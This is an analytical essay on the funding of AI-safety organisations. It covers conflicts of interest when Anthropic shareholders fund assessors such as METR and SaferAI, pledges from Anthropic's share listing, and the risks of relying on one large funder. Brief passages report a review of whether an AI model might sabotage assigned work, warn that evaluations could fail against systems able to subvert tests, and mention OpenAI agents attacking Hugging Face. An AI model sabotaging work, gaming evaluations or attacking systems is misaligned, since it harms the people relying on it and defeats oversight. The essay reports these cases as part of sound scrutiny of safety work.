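Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone so worried about AI invests in it, but argues that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him and that he can give more when he is richer. He also thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should do best. The shares would then fund his donations when they matter most, but only if he can sell them in time, which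 he has acknowledged is a big constraint. These are reasons for buying the shares, but they don't address the conflict of interest that arises when a shareholder pays for assessments of the company.

### Board seats and family ties

Accounts of Tallinn's role at Anthropic conflict. Semafor reported that he took no board seat and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about the ties between AI companies and their assessors, says Tallinn sits on the board as an observer, who can normally attend meetings but not vote. Anthropic's announcements of new directors wouldn't show whether this is true, because an observer isn't a director. The article also gives the same figure, $336 million, for Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 and for its grants to all causes since 2011, so its claim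 about Tallinn needs better evidence.

While Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board, he had duties to the company as a director and also worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants. When Jay Kreps, a software executive, became a director, Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy. He said the seat conflicted with his work there and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

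Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has closer ties to Anthropic because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In 2021 he left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic. But he stayed at Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run until July 2023 (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). He therefore set the standard for AI safety grants after FTX's collapse while his wife was running one of the companies that the field studies.

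Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role in it, especially given his marriage. He planned to stay on the board, and Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists him as one of five directors, though the entry may be out of date.

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Anthropic confirmed this to Mathews and Goldman (2025) for their article *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. If Wikipedia is right, a director of the field's largest funder now helps write rules that outside assessors judge. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient's grants.

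Joe Carlsmith made the same move. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he describes joining the company to help design Claude's character after working at Open Philanthropy since 2019.

Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He is right that most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook shares, but its co-founder works at Anthropic, which makes it harder to accept that its personal stakes are small. They may grow if Anthropic's staff give through Coefficient. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discusses that possibility.

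### METR's money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them.

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR's current list of supporters includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced this funding jointly for METR and RAND. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, staff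 of the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also receives some income from a small contract with the European AI Office.

The list also includes "many others" and pooled funds such as Longview's, so some of the money could have come originally from Moskovitz. But METR probably doesn't depend on any one donor. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* gives METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and reports that no source supplied half or more of it. An AI system wrote that summary, so the figures are approximate.

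Tallinn's part in METR's funding is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, about 4% of a year's revenue according to Impala's figures. This consisted of a $120,000 speculation grant and a $428,000 dollar-for-dollar matching pledge with a deadline of 30 September 2026. SFF uses these pledges partly to make organisations less dependent on its funder. To claim the full amount, METR needed to raise only about 3% of its annual revenue from outside donors, so the pledge probably changed little.

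METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. Its policy used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

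METR's current rule doesn't mention shareholders who work elsewhere. METR would have to refuse $1,000 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, but it can take $548,000 from Tallinn, whose financial interest in the company may be much larger. METR also has a fuller conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't mitigate, but outsiders could more easily check a general rule on shareholders' money.

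Other assessors accept money that METR turns down. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies and others should pay evaluators fairly, as in more established industries. Apollo also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund raised over $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, has managed the fund directly since the previous manager announced its own closure in 2025, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI and SecureBio, which both receive SFF money, also got grants from the fund.

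### METR's need for access

METR could replace a donor, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR has acknowledged that companies are not legally required to give outsiders the access they need for safety tests. METR also uses a large number of free tokens from the companies, which charge for use of their models by the token. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

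METR's access to AI companies was informal at first. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had piloted tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangement with either, and that outside evaluators needed commitments they could rely on. By 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies, all for its first *Frontier Risk Report*.

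METR sent each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and security details, but the right of approval could also let them withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers would struggle to tell the difference. METR also keeps some details of its relationships with companies confidential. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which also cover its funding.

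Hiring also ties assessors to AI companies, though more weakly. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly for researchers with AI companies, whose pay offers are rising rapidly. A researcher who might want a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if METR takes no money from the company.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, relies much less on private access. It grades twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, and publishes its method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls Tallinn SaferAI's main funder. SFF's 2025 recommendation of $311,000 is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, since SaferAI's total income isn't known. All but $4,000 of the recommendation came from the Freedom Track, and $111,000 of it was a matching pledge, also dollar for dollar.

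SaferAI has received money from an Anthropic shareholder, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board advises it on technical projects, including the rating method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

SaferAI has nevertheless rated Anthropic poorly. According to the same article, it has downgraded the company three times, although the scores listed there show only two drops, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first among the twelve companies.

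Ranking first may help Anthropic more than a higher score would. Fortune reports that business customers favour the company partly because of its focus on safety, and a customer choosing between AI companies mostly cares how they compare. A biased rater could lower every company's score and still help Anthropic by ranking it first. This doesn't mean SaferAI has done so, and Anthropic may have better safety practices than its rivals, as Tallinn thinks. Because the method is public, a rater with no ties to Anthropic could apply the same criteria and see whether it still comes first.

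### How dependence could weaken criticism without interference

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares the field to medical research. When a drug company funds the institute that tests its drugs, people usually demand safeguards, even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest. The institute may never have to report that the company's best-selling drug is dangerous. If it does, it must be able to survive losing the company's funding, and by then it is too late to find other donors. On this view, an assessor needs independence in advance, so a record of honest reports can't prove that it will still be independent when a finding threatens its donor.

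Much of the effect could come from close decisions. Suppose an assessor makes 20 difficult judgements in a report on a company's safety plan, and worry about a donor leads it to choose the milder wording in three of them. Each judgement would be defensible, but the report as a whole would be more reassuring than it should be, even though nobody had asked for changes.

As with think tanks, donors help decide which assessors exist. A donor who thinks Anthropic is a careful company in a dangerous industry may prefer to fund tests that help it be more careful, rather than research into whether it should be operating at all. That preference could be sincere and unrelated to the donor's shares, but the resulting funding choices would still benefit shareholders.

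The argument about donors is fairly weak for METR because Tallinn supplies so little of its income. The argument about access is stronger, since METR can't review Anthropic's internal evidence without Anthropic's cooperation. Access matters less for SaferAI, which can work from public documents but may depend heavily on donations from one shareholder.

### Money for Anthropic's critics

One reply is that Tallinn funds people who want much stricter limits on AI companies than most assessors propose. The figures below come from SFF's 2025 round.

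| Recipient | Work | Recommended | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Argues for a halt to the most advanced AI development | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| METR | Tests models and reviews companies' risk reports | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | Criticises AI companies' safety practices | $371,000 | – |
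| SaferAI | Rates companies' risk management | $311,000 | $111,000 |

MIRI, Palisade and AI Lab Watch together received recommendations of $3.1 million, more than three and a half times as much as METR and SaferAI. The most relevant example is AI Lab Watch, which was Zach Stein-Perlman's work. Before Tallinn funded it, Stein-Perlman had questioned whether the body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission had any real power, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and had criticised the weak access that companies gave to outside testers, in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. In 2026 he helped to direct Tallinn's money as an SFF recommender. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic from criticism would be unlikely to have chosen him.

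Tallinn has criticised Anthropic too. He told Semafor that it was more safety-conscious than any other AI company he had seen, but that he wasn't sure it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. He was disappointed that it didn't sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He also wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies can use to train new models, which could reduce the value of his own shares.

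The reply is less convincing for Moskovitz. Holly Elmore's complaint that the movement's main institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause counts against it, though it isn't clear that Anthropic's share price influenced their refusal.

Funding outspoken critics also doesn't show that technical assessors are equally free to criticise. Politicians and customers already expect MIRI to oppose what Anthropic does, so they may discount another warning from it. A damaging report from METR, which works with Anthropic and has praised it, would be harder to dismiss and could cost shareholders more.

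### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, according to METR's list of publications. The October review examined Anthropic's assessment of whether one of its models might sabotage the work people gave it. METR welcomed Anthropic's decision to seek an outside review, but warned that the review had taken many of the company's claims on trust. METR added that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review, and that the techniques in Anthropic's report seemed insufficient for future systems able to subvert tests.

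Anthropic let METR review two more risk reports in the next seven months and took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*. This is evidence that an assessor can criticise a company publicly without losing access. But the October criticism was mostly about the limits of the review itself and came with praise, so Anthropic's reaction is weak evidence of what would happen if METR advised against releasing an important model.

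Publication is a better safeguard for some of this work than for the rest. Other researchers can repeat METR's tests on publicly available models and check SaferAI's grades against companies' published policies. They can't check METR's reading of confidential records, where its judgement matters most, or see which tests it decided not to run and which findings it never wrote up.

The same assessors also investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Reports that damage OpenAI could benefit Anthropic's shareholders, so assessors biased towards their donors might treat OpenAI more harshly rather than Anthropic more leniently. Researchers could check for this bias by comparing how METR treats similar evidence from the two companies, although differences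 in the access they provide would complicate the comparison.

### Why the absence of visible interference settles little

No public evidence shows Tallinn, Moskovitz or Coefficient asking METR or SaferAI to change a finding about Anthropic. But assessors could be cautious without being told to be, and neither that caution nor the choice of grantees would leave many traces. Suppose someone is 50% confident that dependence on these donors has softened the groups' criticism. If it has, there might still be a 90% chance of seeing no interference, compared with 100% if it hasn't. Seeing no interference should then lower the person's confidence only to about 47%.

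Outsiders can probably learn more from a few critical reports than from years without a known threat from a donor, because a timid assessor would be less likely to publish such reports. As an invented example, if downgrades like SaferAI's had a 30% chance of happening with softened criticism and a 60% chance without it, the same person's confidence that criticism was being softened would fall from 50% to 33%.

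They would learn even more from a case in which an honest assessment could lose the assessor funding or access, such as SaferAI moving Anthropic out of first place or METR publicly opposing the release of a new Claude model. The most useful evidence would then be whether SFF renewed its grant and whether Anthropic kept giving METR access.

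## New AI fortunes and the case for a second large funder

Anthropic's rise in value has enriched its founders and staff far more than it enriched Tallinn and Moskovitz, and many of them have pledged shares to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a fortune of similar size. Even a small part of this money could give existential-risk organisations a second funder as large as Coefficient Giving, but very little of it had reached these organisations by late November 2026.

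### The two share listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17.

Most of the people who pledged shares can't use them yet. Lock-up agreements stop the seven founders, and anyone else with more than 0.5% of the company, from selling for up to 365 days. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, although staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Charities hoping for staff gifts should therefore plan to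 get through the first months of 2027 without them.

The founders did sell more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought in over $1.9 billion before tax, slightly more than Manifund expected all funders to give to AI safety in 2026. It is unclear how much of this they will donate. At least one founder plans an early gift to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

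OpenAI has not listed its shares. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 without choosing a date (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In August, its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). After Anthropic's debut, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* still gave 2027 as the earliest likely year.

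### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

The table values each pledge at the offer price.

| Pledge | $bn | What must happen before a charity gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the founders' shares | 112 | The lock-up ends and the founders choose recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | 71 | Shareholders approve the fund and it starts making grants |
| Anthropic's match of staff gifts | 46 | Staff carry out their own pledges |
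| Staff pledges | 20 | The lock-up ends and staff give the shares |

The total is about $250 billion, roughly 135 times what Manifund expected the whole field to receive in 2026. The founders' figure of $112 billion is fairly reliable. It is 80% of seven fortunes that Forbes estimates at about $20 billion each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*.

The other three figures come from a TechCrunch analysis summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, converted from a price of about $95. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. It gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new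 'public benefit' fund*. The size of the staff pledges is the least certain figure in the table because TechCrunch had to estimate it.

The Public Benefit Fund may not have its shares yet, although UA.News describes it as already having them. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* reported in October that shareholders still had to approve the fund after the listing. Approval is very likely because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote.

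### From a pledge to a grant

Even after a donor has moved pledged shares into a foundation or a DAF, a charity can't spend the money until the foundation or the DAF's sponsor makes a grant, and annual grants can be a small fraction of the assets. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient estimated in July 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors had perhaps $400 billion in prospective charitable assets between them, about half of it at the Foundation. The Foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026, or about 0.5% of its assets. Manifund estimates the Foundation's AI resilience work at a quarter of that $1 billion.

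Anthropic's staff may leave a similar gap. The company works with DAF providers such as Daffy, so an employee can presumably fulfil a pledge and trigger the company's match by moving shares into a DAF, before any operating charity receives money. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, called DAFs "a scandal" and said wealth advisers were marketing them to newly rich Anthropic employees. Berger was less worried, because DAFs pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich thought young employees with little time for philanthropy would be tempted to leave the money in DAFs while they learned how to give.

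If all $66 billion from the staff pledges and the match went into DAFs, a 20% payout would release about $13 billion in the first year, and a 5% payout $3.3 billion. Either amount is far more than existential-risk organisations could use, so the donors' choice of causes matters more to them than the payout rate.

Forecasts of annual giving from all the AI money differ even more. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated at least $37 billion a year in a widely read essay. Berger thought donors might reasonably spend 10% a year, or $40 billion, but stressed that both share prices and the speed of giving were very uncertain. Reich pointed out that wealthy people have historically given only about 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, which would mean $4–6 billion. That rate is probably too low here, because it describes giving from private wealth, and half of this money already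 belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a charity. Berger expects the Foundation to become a private foundation eventually, and the 5% payout rule would then require about $10 billion a year from it alone.

#### Which causes the first money has gone to

Anthropic's first large commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and it separately gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. The Public Benefit Fund may support traditional non-profits or pay people directly, but it won't fund lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That could rule out some of the policy groups that most need a new donor.

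Staff may choose differently. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. But some organisations couldn't accept it. METR, for example, refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

#### Growth at Longview and Macroscopic

Two existing funders have grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, a pace equivalent to about $350 million a year. A later projection was lower, at $200 million. Macroscopic planned to increase its giving from $30 million to $100 million. It is unclear how much of this growth comes from AI shares.

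Longview and Macroscopic together provided 16% of the money on Manifund's list in 2025, and their projected share for 2026 is also 16% because they have grown about as fast as the field. Coefficient has grown more slowly, so its projected share falls from 72% to 54%. Almost half of that fall is due to the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, without which Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

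### The argument for two funders of the same size

In July 2026, the adviser who proposed the replacement test asked donors to imagine two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient is twice as big and one in which there are two Coefficients of its present size. He preferred the second. He would gain if donors spread their money, because he also runs a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year, and he thinks it could do more with $50–100 million.

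His comparison greatly changes the field's figures. The table shows the 2026 projections with $1 billion added in each of the two ways.

| | Coefficient doubles | A second funder of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share | 70% | 35% |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized funders | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| How much more the others must give if the largest leaves | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |

One of his reasons is that a single programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can determine whether a grantee survives. He also recalled strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Suppose a charity's only funder has a 5% chance of dropping it in any year. If two funders each provide half its income and decide independently, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing half rises to 9.5%. The average loss stays at 5% of income. The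 charity still gains, provided both funders want to support it, because it can often survive a year on half its income but not on nothing.

The adviser also thinks capable people notice one another's mistakes more easily when they work for different organisations. Open Philanthropy was slow to start in technical AI safety, and no other funder was large enough to fill the gap, which supports his view. He also worries that one funder's scandal or financial loss could harm a whole field, and cites FTX as a precedent.

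His point about small grants is right but doesn't support creating a second funder of Coefficient's size. He argues that one organisation can't easily handle both $100,000 and $100 million grants, because they need different checks, deadlines and attitudes to risk. Open Philanthropy gave up its small student-group grants partly for this reason. But a second billion-dollar funder would have the same difficulty. Small grants need several small, fast funders, which could pass their best projects on to larger ones.

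He also doubts that existing organisations can grow fast enough. Coefficient and GiveWell together granted about $1.4 billion in 2025, and he doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. Even if both doubled their giving every year, they would need nearly five years to reach Ransohoff's $37 billion. Without new funders, much of the money could sit in accounts for years.

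### Objections to more funders

Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and a new foundation might hire them away from existing ones. In mid-2026 Coefficient had about 70 people working on AI safety grants, or one for every $14 million it expected to give. The OpenAI Foundation had two people on AI resilience, or one for every $125 million. A second funder staffed like Coefficient would need about 70 people in a field where Open Philanthropy had struggled to find even one senior technical outsider. The adviser points to the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs, some of whom are very good at choosing projects. They would help most in global health, and few of them could judge whether a proposed test can detect deception in an AI model.

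New grantmakers would probably also choose less well at first, as the adviser accepts. This matters less if they fund good projects that Good Ventures won't. Open Philanthropy estimated that outside donors' grants to such projects could do two to five times as much good per dollar as further grants from Good Ventures. If that still holds, a new funder could achieve half as much good with those grants as Coefficient's staff would expect and still match or beat another dollar from Good Ventures. But a new funder that hires Coefficient's staff and adopts its standards could end up funding much the same projects, and this reason for accepting weaker grant choices would no longer apply.

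Having more funders also requires more coordination. Two of them may pay for the same work without knowing it, and charities have to write more applications and reports. These problems seem small compared with the risk of losing 80% of a budget, but they are worst for small organisations with no fundraising staff.

### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection is that a second large funder makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project, such as research that accidentally makes dangerous AI easier to build. When several funders can each pay for a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The risk grows with each additional funder, even if all of them are careful and well-intentioned, because any of them could misjudge the project.

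If *n* funders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Independent judgment also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 40% chance of missing a good project, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4ⁿ.

Funders who know the same people and read the same advice won't judge independently. In a simple model, they all follow one shared opinion half the time and judge separately the other half, so the correlation between any two funders' mistakes is 0.5.

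| Funders | Harmful project funded, independent | Harmful project funded, correlated | Good project missed by all, independent | Good project missed by all, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 15 | 79% | 45% | almost 0% | 20% |

Correlation makes the curse milder, but it also removes much of the benefit of having more funders. At least one of five independent funders will almost always support a good project, but five correlated funders all miss it about a fifth of the time. Adding funders cannot bring that rate below 20%, because they all make the same mistake whenever the shared opinion is wrong.

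These figures make a much stronger case for a second funder than for a fifteenth. If 90 of 100 proposals are good, 10 are harmful, and funders' judgements are correlated, moving from one funder to two adds about 11 good projects and about half a harmful one. The second funder is therefore worth adding unless a typical harmful project does more than about 24 times as much harm as a typical good one does good. Moving from five funders to fifteen adds about half a good project and two harmful ones. The calculation ignores budgets and assumes that one funder can pay for a whole project, so it probably exaggerates both effects for expensive projects.

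The adviser expects fewer than fifteen large funders to emerge, which he thinks is few enough to avoid the worst of the curse. But even with ten independent funders, at least one would back a harmful project 65% of the time. His stronger argument is that funders can talk to each other. A funder who learns that four others rejected a project as dangerous should become more doubtful, and a lone funder gets no such warning. The philosophers who named the curse also recommended sharing information and giving weight to what the rest of the group would do.

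But funders who agree on everything no longer correct one another's blind spots. They could limit this problem by sharing warnings about specific dangers but not their opinions about which good projects deserve money. A warning that a study could help someone make a weapon is useful to every funder, while telling the others that a project is unfashionable mostly makes it harder for the project to find a funder who disagrees.

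### Whether the new donors will use the same advisers

Berger expects new AI donors to defer to organisations like Coefficient for "well under 50 percent" of the money. He said the OpenAI Foundation would make its own decisions and some of the other donors would listen to Coefficient some of the time. His forecast should reassure people who worry about donor concentration in philanthropy as a whole, but it doesn't show how concentrated existential-risk funding will be. If donors sent Coefficient a quarter of the roughly $200 billion outside the OpenAI Foundation and it spent 10% of that each year, it would have another $5 billion a year, about five times what it directed across all causes in 2025. If few of the other donors chose AI safety, Coefficient could become even more dominant in that field while handling only a small part of the new money.

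In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to give their money away within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but they can usually manage only two of these. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient is a way to do all three, so many donors might choose it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who leads the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than knowing Anthropic employees.

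The founders could do the most to disperse control. Each has pledged about $16 billion, twice what Coefficient has directed since 2014. Spending just over 6% of that a year would let a single founder give $1 billion annually, as much as Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Seven separate foundations with different staff would greatly change the field. But the founders have worked closely together for years, and one of them, Daniela Amodei, is married to Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, so their foundations might not judge projects very independently.

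They may also control more than their own pledges. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven will decide by majority vote how to cast their 50.1% of the votes. If they also choose who runs the Public Benefit Fund, they will direct nearly three quarters of the money in the table of pledges. A separate trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic announced the fund in October without explaining how it would work. If outsiders chose the fund's grants, it would be a more independent source of money for charities that a founder already supports.

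### Dependence on one industry's shares

Donors who choose their grants separately may still lose money at the same time. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist in which more than half of 32 very large listings lost at least 50% at some point in their first year. The founders' lock-up covers most of that first year. If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offer price, its founders, staff and Public Benefit Fund would all have half as much to give. Tallinn and Moskovitz would probably lose money too, assuming Tallinn still holds his Anthropic shares.

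A fall of that size would still leave about $125 billion in pledges, nearly 70 times the field's projected funding for 2026, so donors would be very unlikely to run out of money for AI safety. But they might wait for share prices to recover before giving. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in 2022 even though it was still solvent. A wider collapse in AI shares would be worse, because it would also reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

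Coefficient is already spending in anticipation of this wealth. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, saying it expected considerably more funding in future. It also warned that much of that funding depended on extremely volatile assets. A charity that adds an Anthropic founder as a donor may therefore be less protected than it appears, even if the founder and Coefficient never discuss a grant.

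Donors could reduce this risk by selling some shares and holding other assets until they make their grants. They would give away less if AI shares kept rising, but they would have more to give after a crash, when charities would need it most. When Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell in April 2026, so many kept their shares that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Keeping them has paid off so far, but it has also left more of the staff's future giving dependent on one company.

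## Safeguards and how they fare across the cases

New AI fortunes may eventually make the field less reliant on Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, but charities need some protection before then. Dependence on a few donors can distort what people study or fund, make a charity's income unstable, or weaken its independence and its reputation for independence. Most safeguards help with only one of these problems.

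| Case | At stake | How the harm arose or could arise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' withdrawal, 2024 | Stability, priorities | The donor left areas it didn't want to answer for | Strong for lost grants, weak for caution among other grantees |
| Tallinn's fund | Priorities, stability | A few overloaded recommenders directed large sums that still came from one person | Strong for who directed the money, weak for the quality of the grants |
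| FTX, 2022 | Stability | The donor committed fraud and his company went bankrupt | Strong |
| Research priorities | Priorities | An adviser was slow to fund technical work, and some researchers feared offending funders | An admission for the delay, private reports for the fear |
| Washington policy groups | Independence | One donor built up several groups, and opponents used the shared funding against them | Strong for the ties and the attacks, none for instructions about findings |
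| Assessors of AI companies | Independence | Anthropic shareholders fund groups that assess Anthropic | Fairly strong for the ties, none for interference |
| New AI fortunes | Priorities, stability | New donors may use the same advisers and own the same shares | Forecasts only |

The evidence is best for lost money because charities publish their accounts but not lists of topics they decided to avoid. The table therefore doesn't show that instability is the biggest problem.

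### Caps on one donor's share

An organisation can limit how much of its budget it accepts from one donor, but a board that sets its own limit can also raise it when it needs the money. GiveWell decided in October 2013 to ask Good Ventures for at most 20% of its operating budget. Open Philanthropy was then a small project inside GiveWell, but within two years it accounted for about half of GiveWell's expenses. As GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) explains, the board then set separate limits of 20% for its work on top charities and 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project, which together allowed Good Ventures to pay about 35% of the total.

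Open Philanthropy had a looser limit for its grantees. In its early years it was wary of supplying more than half of an organisation's funding, because this would make the organisation fragile. Sometimes it gave only as much as all the other donors combined. Holden Karnofsky later said Open Philanthropy was only nervous about going above half, though many people had taken this for a firm rule. It went above half for many organisations connected with effective altruism, and sometimes supplied 95%. Karnofsky still thought it unhealthy to be the only funder, since the grantee would worry about annoying Open Philanthropy and would have no other donors to fall back on.

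If the cap is a share *c* of the budget and other donors give *O*, the main donor can give at most *cO*/(1 − *c*). The table assumes that the others give $1 million and the main donor gives this maximum.

| Cap | Main donor's maximum | Total budget | Budget if the others give $200,000 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25m | $1.25m | $1.0m |
| 50% | $1m | $2m | $1.6m |
| Two thirds | $2m | $3m | $2.4m |
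| 80% | $4m | $5m | $4.0m |

With a 50% cap, each dollar lost from an outside donor reduces the charity's budget by two dollars, because the main donor's grant falls by the same amount. The cap limits the damage if Good Ventures leaves but makes the loss of a smaller donor more serious. The main donor could reduce that loss by keeping its grant steady for a year after an outside donor leaves. The budget in the second row would then fall to $1.8 million instead of $1.6 million, and the main donor's share would rise to 56% for that year.

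According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy sometimes used another method, estimating how much longtermist money was available to an organisation and paying its own share, often about two thirds. This divides the cost fairly between funders, but it makes each organisation's budget as concentrated as the field. At its 2025 share of 72%, Coefficient would pay $2.57 for every dollar from other funders.

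Caps mainly protect a charity's financial stability. A donor who supplies half the budget can still influence what the charity studies, and opponents can still object to who the donor is. A charity also has to apply the cap to the original donor rather than to each grantmaker. A charity that gets 45% of its income from Coefficient and 15% from the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could exceed a 50% limit on Moskovitz's money without noticing.

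### Whether organisations can diversify

A cap on one donor's share of an organisation's budget is only practical if other donors can fill the rest. Two years after FTX collapsed, one effective altruist argued that most organisations had no such donors. If one donor supplies 89% of a movement's money, its organisations must on average, weighted by budget, get 89% of their income from that donor unless they raise money outside the movement. The 89% was a rough estimate for 2023 that covered all of effective altruism, including global health and animal welfare. On this view, a charity with a budget below $500,000 could still diversify because it barely affects the average, but one with a budget above $5 million had almost no chance.

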